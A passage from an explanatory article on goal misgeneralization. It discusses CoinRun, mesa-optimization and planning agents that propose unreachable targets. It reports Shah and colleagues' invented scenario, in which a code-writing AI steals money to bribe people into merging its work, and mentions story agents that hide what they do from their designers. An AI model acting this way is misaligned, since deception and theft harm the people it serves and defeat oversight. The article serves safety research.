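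Incompetence can also be very dangerous. A car that fails to brake may kill someone without pursuing any goal, so the type of failure alone doesn't determine how much harm it does. The concern about goals is strongest for systems that can act in many ways over a long time, and none of these games contains such a system.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the concern with invented stories. In one, an AI system that writes software has the goal of getting people to click "merge" on its work, and it ends up stealing money to bribe them. They call this story "quite implausible" as written but know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. They say many of their experiments are little evidence of how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice, because they designed those experiments to produce it. They suggest measuring what share of the features that stay fixed in training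 cause goal misgeneralization when changed.

The games show that an agent that fails while still acting skillfully can do more harm than one that fails through incompetence, but they don't show how often this would happen in a more capable system. The agents in the stories know what their designers want and hide what they are doing. There is no evidence that the CoinRun agent does anything similar when it runs past the coin.

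### No claim about an inner optimizer

Much of the worry in the AI safety community concerns *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained network itself contains a process that searches for ways to achieve some objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al.) discusses the possibility that this inner objective differs from the one the designers trained for. A reader could take the CoinRun agent as an example.

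Langosco and colleagues write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". They note that a network can misgeneralize without containing any search, and that a network that does search might still pursue the right objective, possibly by undesirable means. They concede that if mesa-optimization is defined broadly enough, goal misgeneralization may be the same thing as a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective. They chose a different term partly so that it wouldn't depend on any notion of optimization. Shah and colleagues also make no assumption about explicit search.

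Later work on the maze network found channels that track the cheese, but a network can represent where something is and act on that information without comparing possible plans.

### Goals in agents that plan

In some agents, a researcher can read off the goal directly. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a doctoral thesis at McGill University, studies planning agents in which one component proposes future situations as targets and another chooses which target to aim for.

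In a game where the agent can collect a sword and a shield before it faces a monster, about 3% of the proposed targets could never occur, and about 5% were out of reach from the agent's current situation. For example, an agent that already has the sword might aim for a situation in which it has only the shield. Zhao calls the resulting behavior delusional planning and adds an evaluator that learns to reject targets the agent can't reach.

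Zhao classifies goal misgeneralization as a form of delusional planning. For agents like these, he takes goal failures to concern whether a target is valid, and capability failures to concern how well the agent can reach it. He finds this distinction sensible as a description of behavior but did not build his own work on it. The two kinds of failure also overlap in his agents, because evaluating a target requires information about what the agent can do. Fewer mistakes about which targets the agent can reach should therefore reduce both.

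This stretches the original meaning somewhat. The right-hand end of a CoinRun level is a real place, and reaching it earned the full reward throughout training, whereas an impossible target is a planning error that may never have earned any reward.
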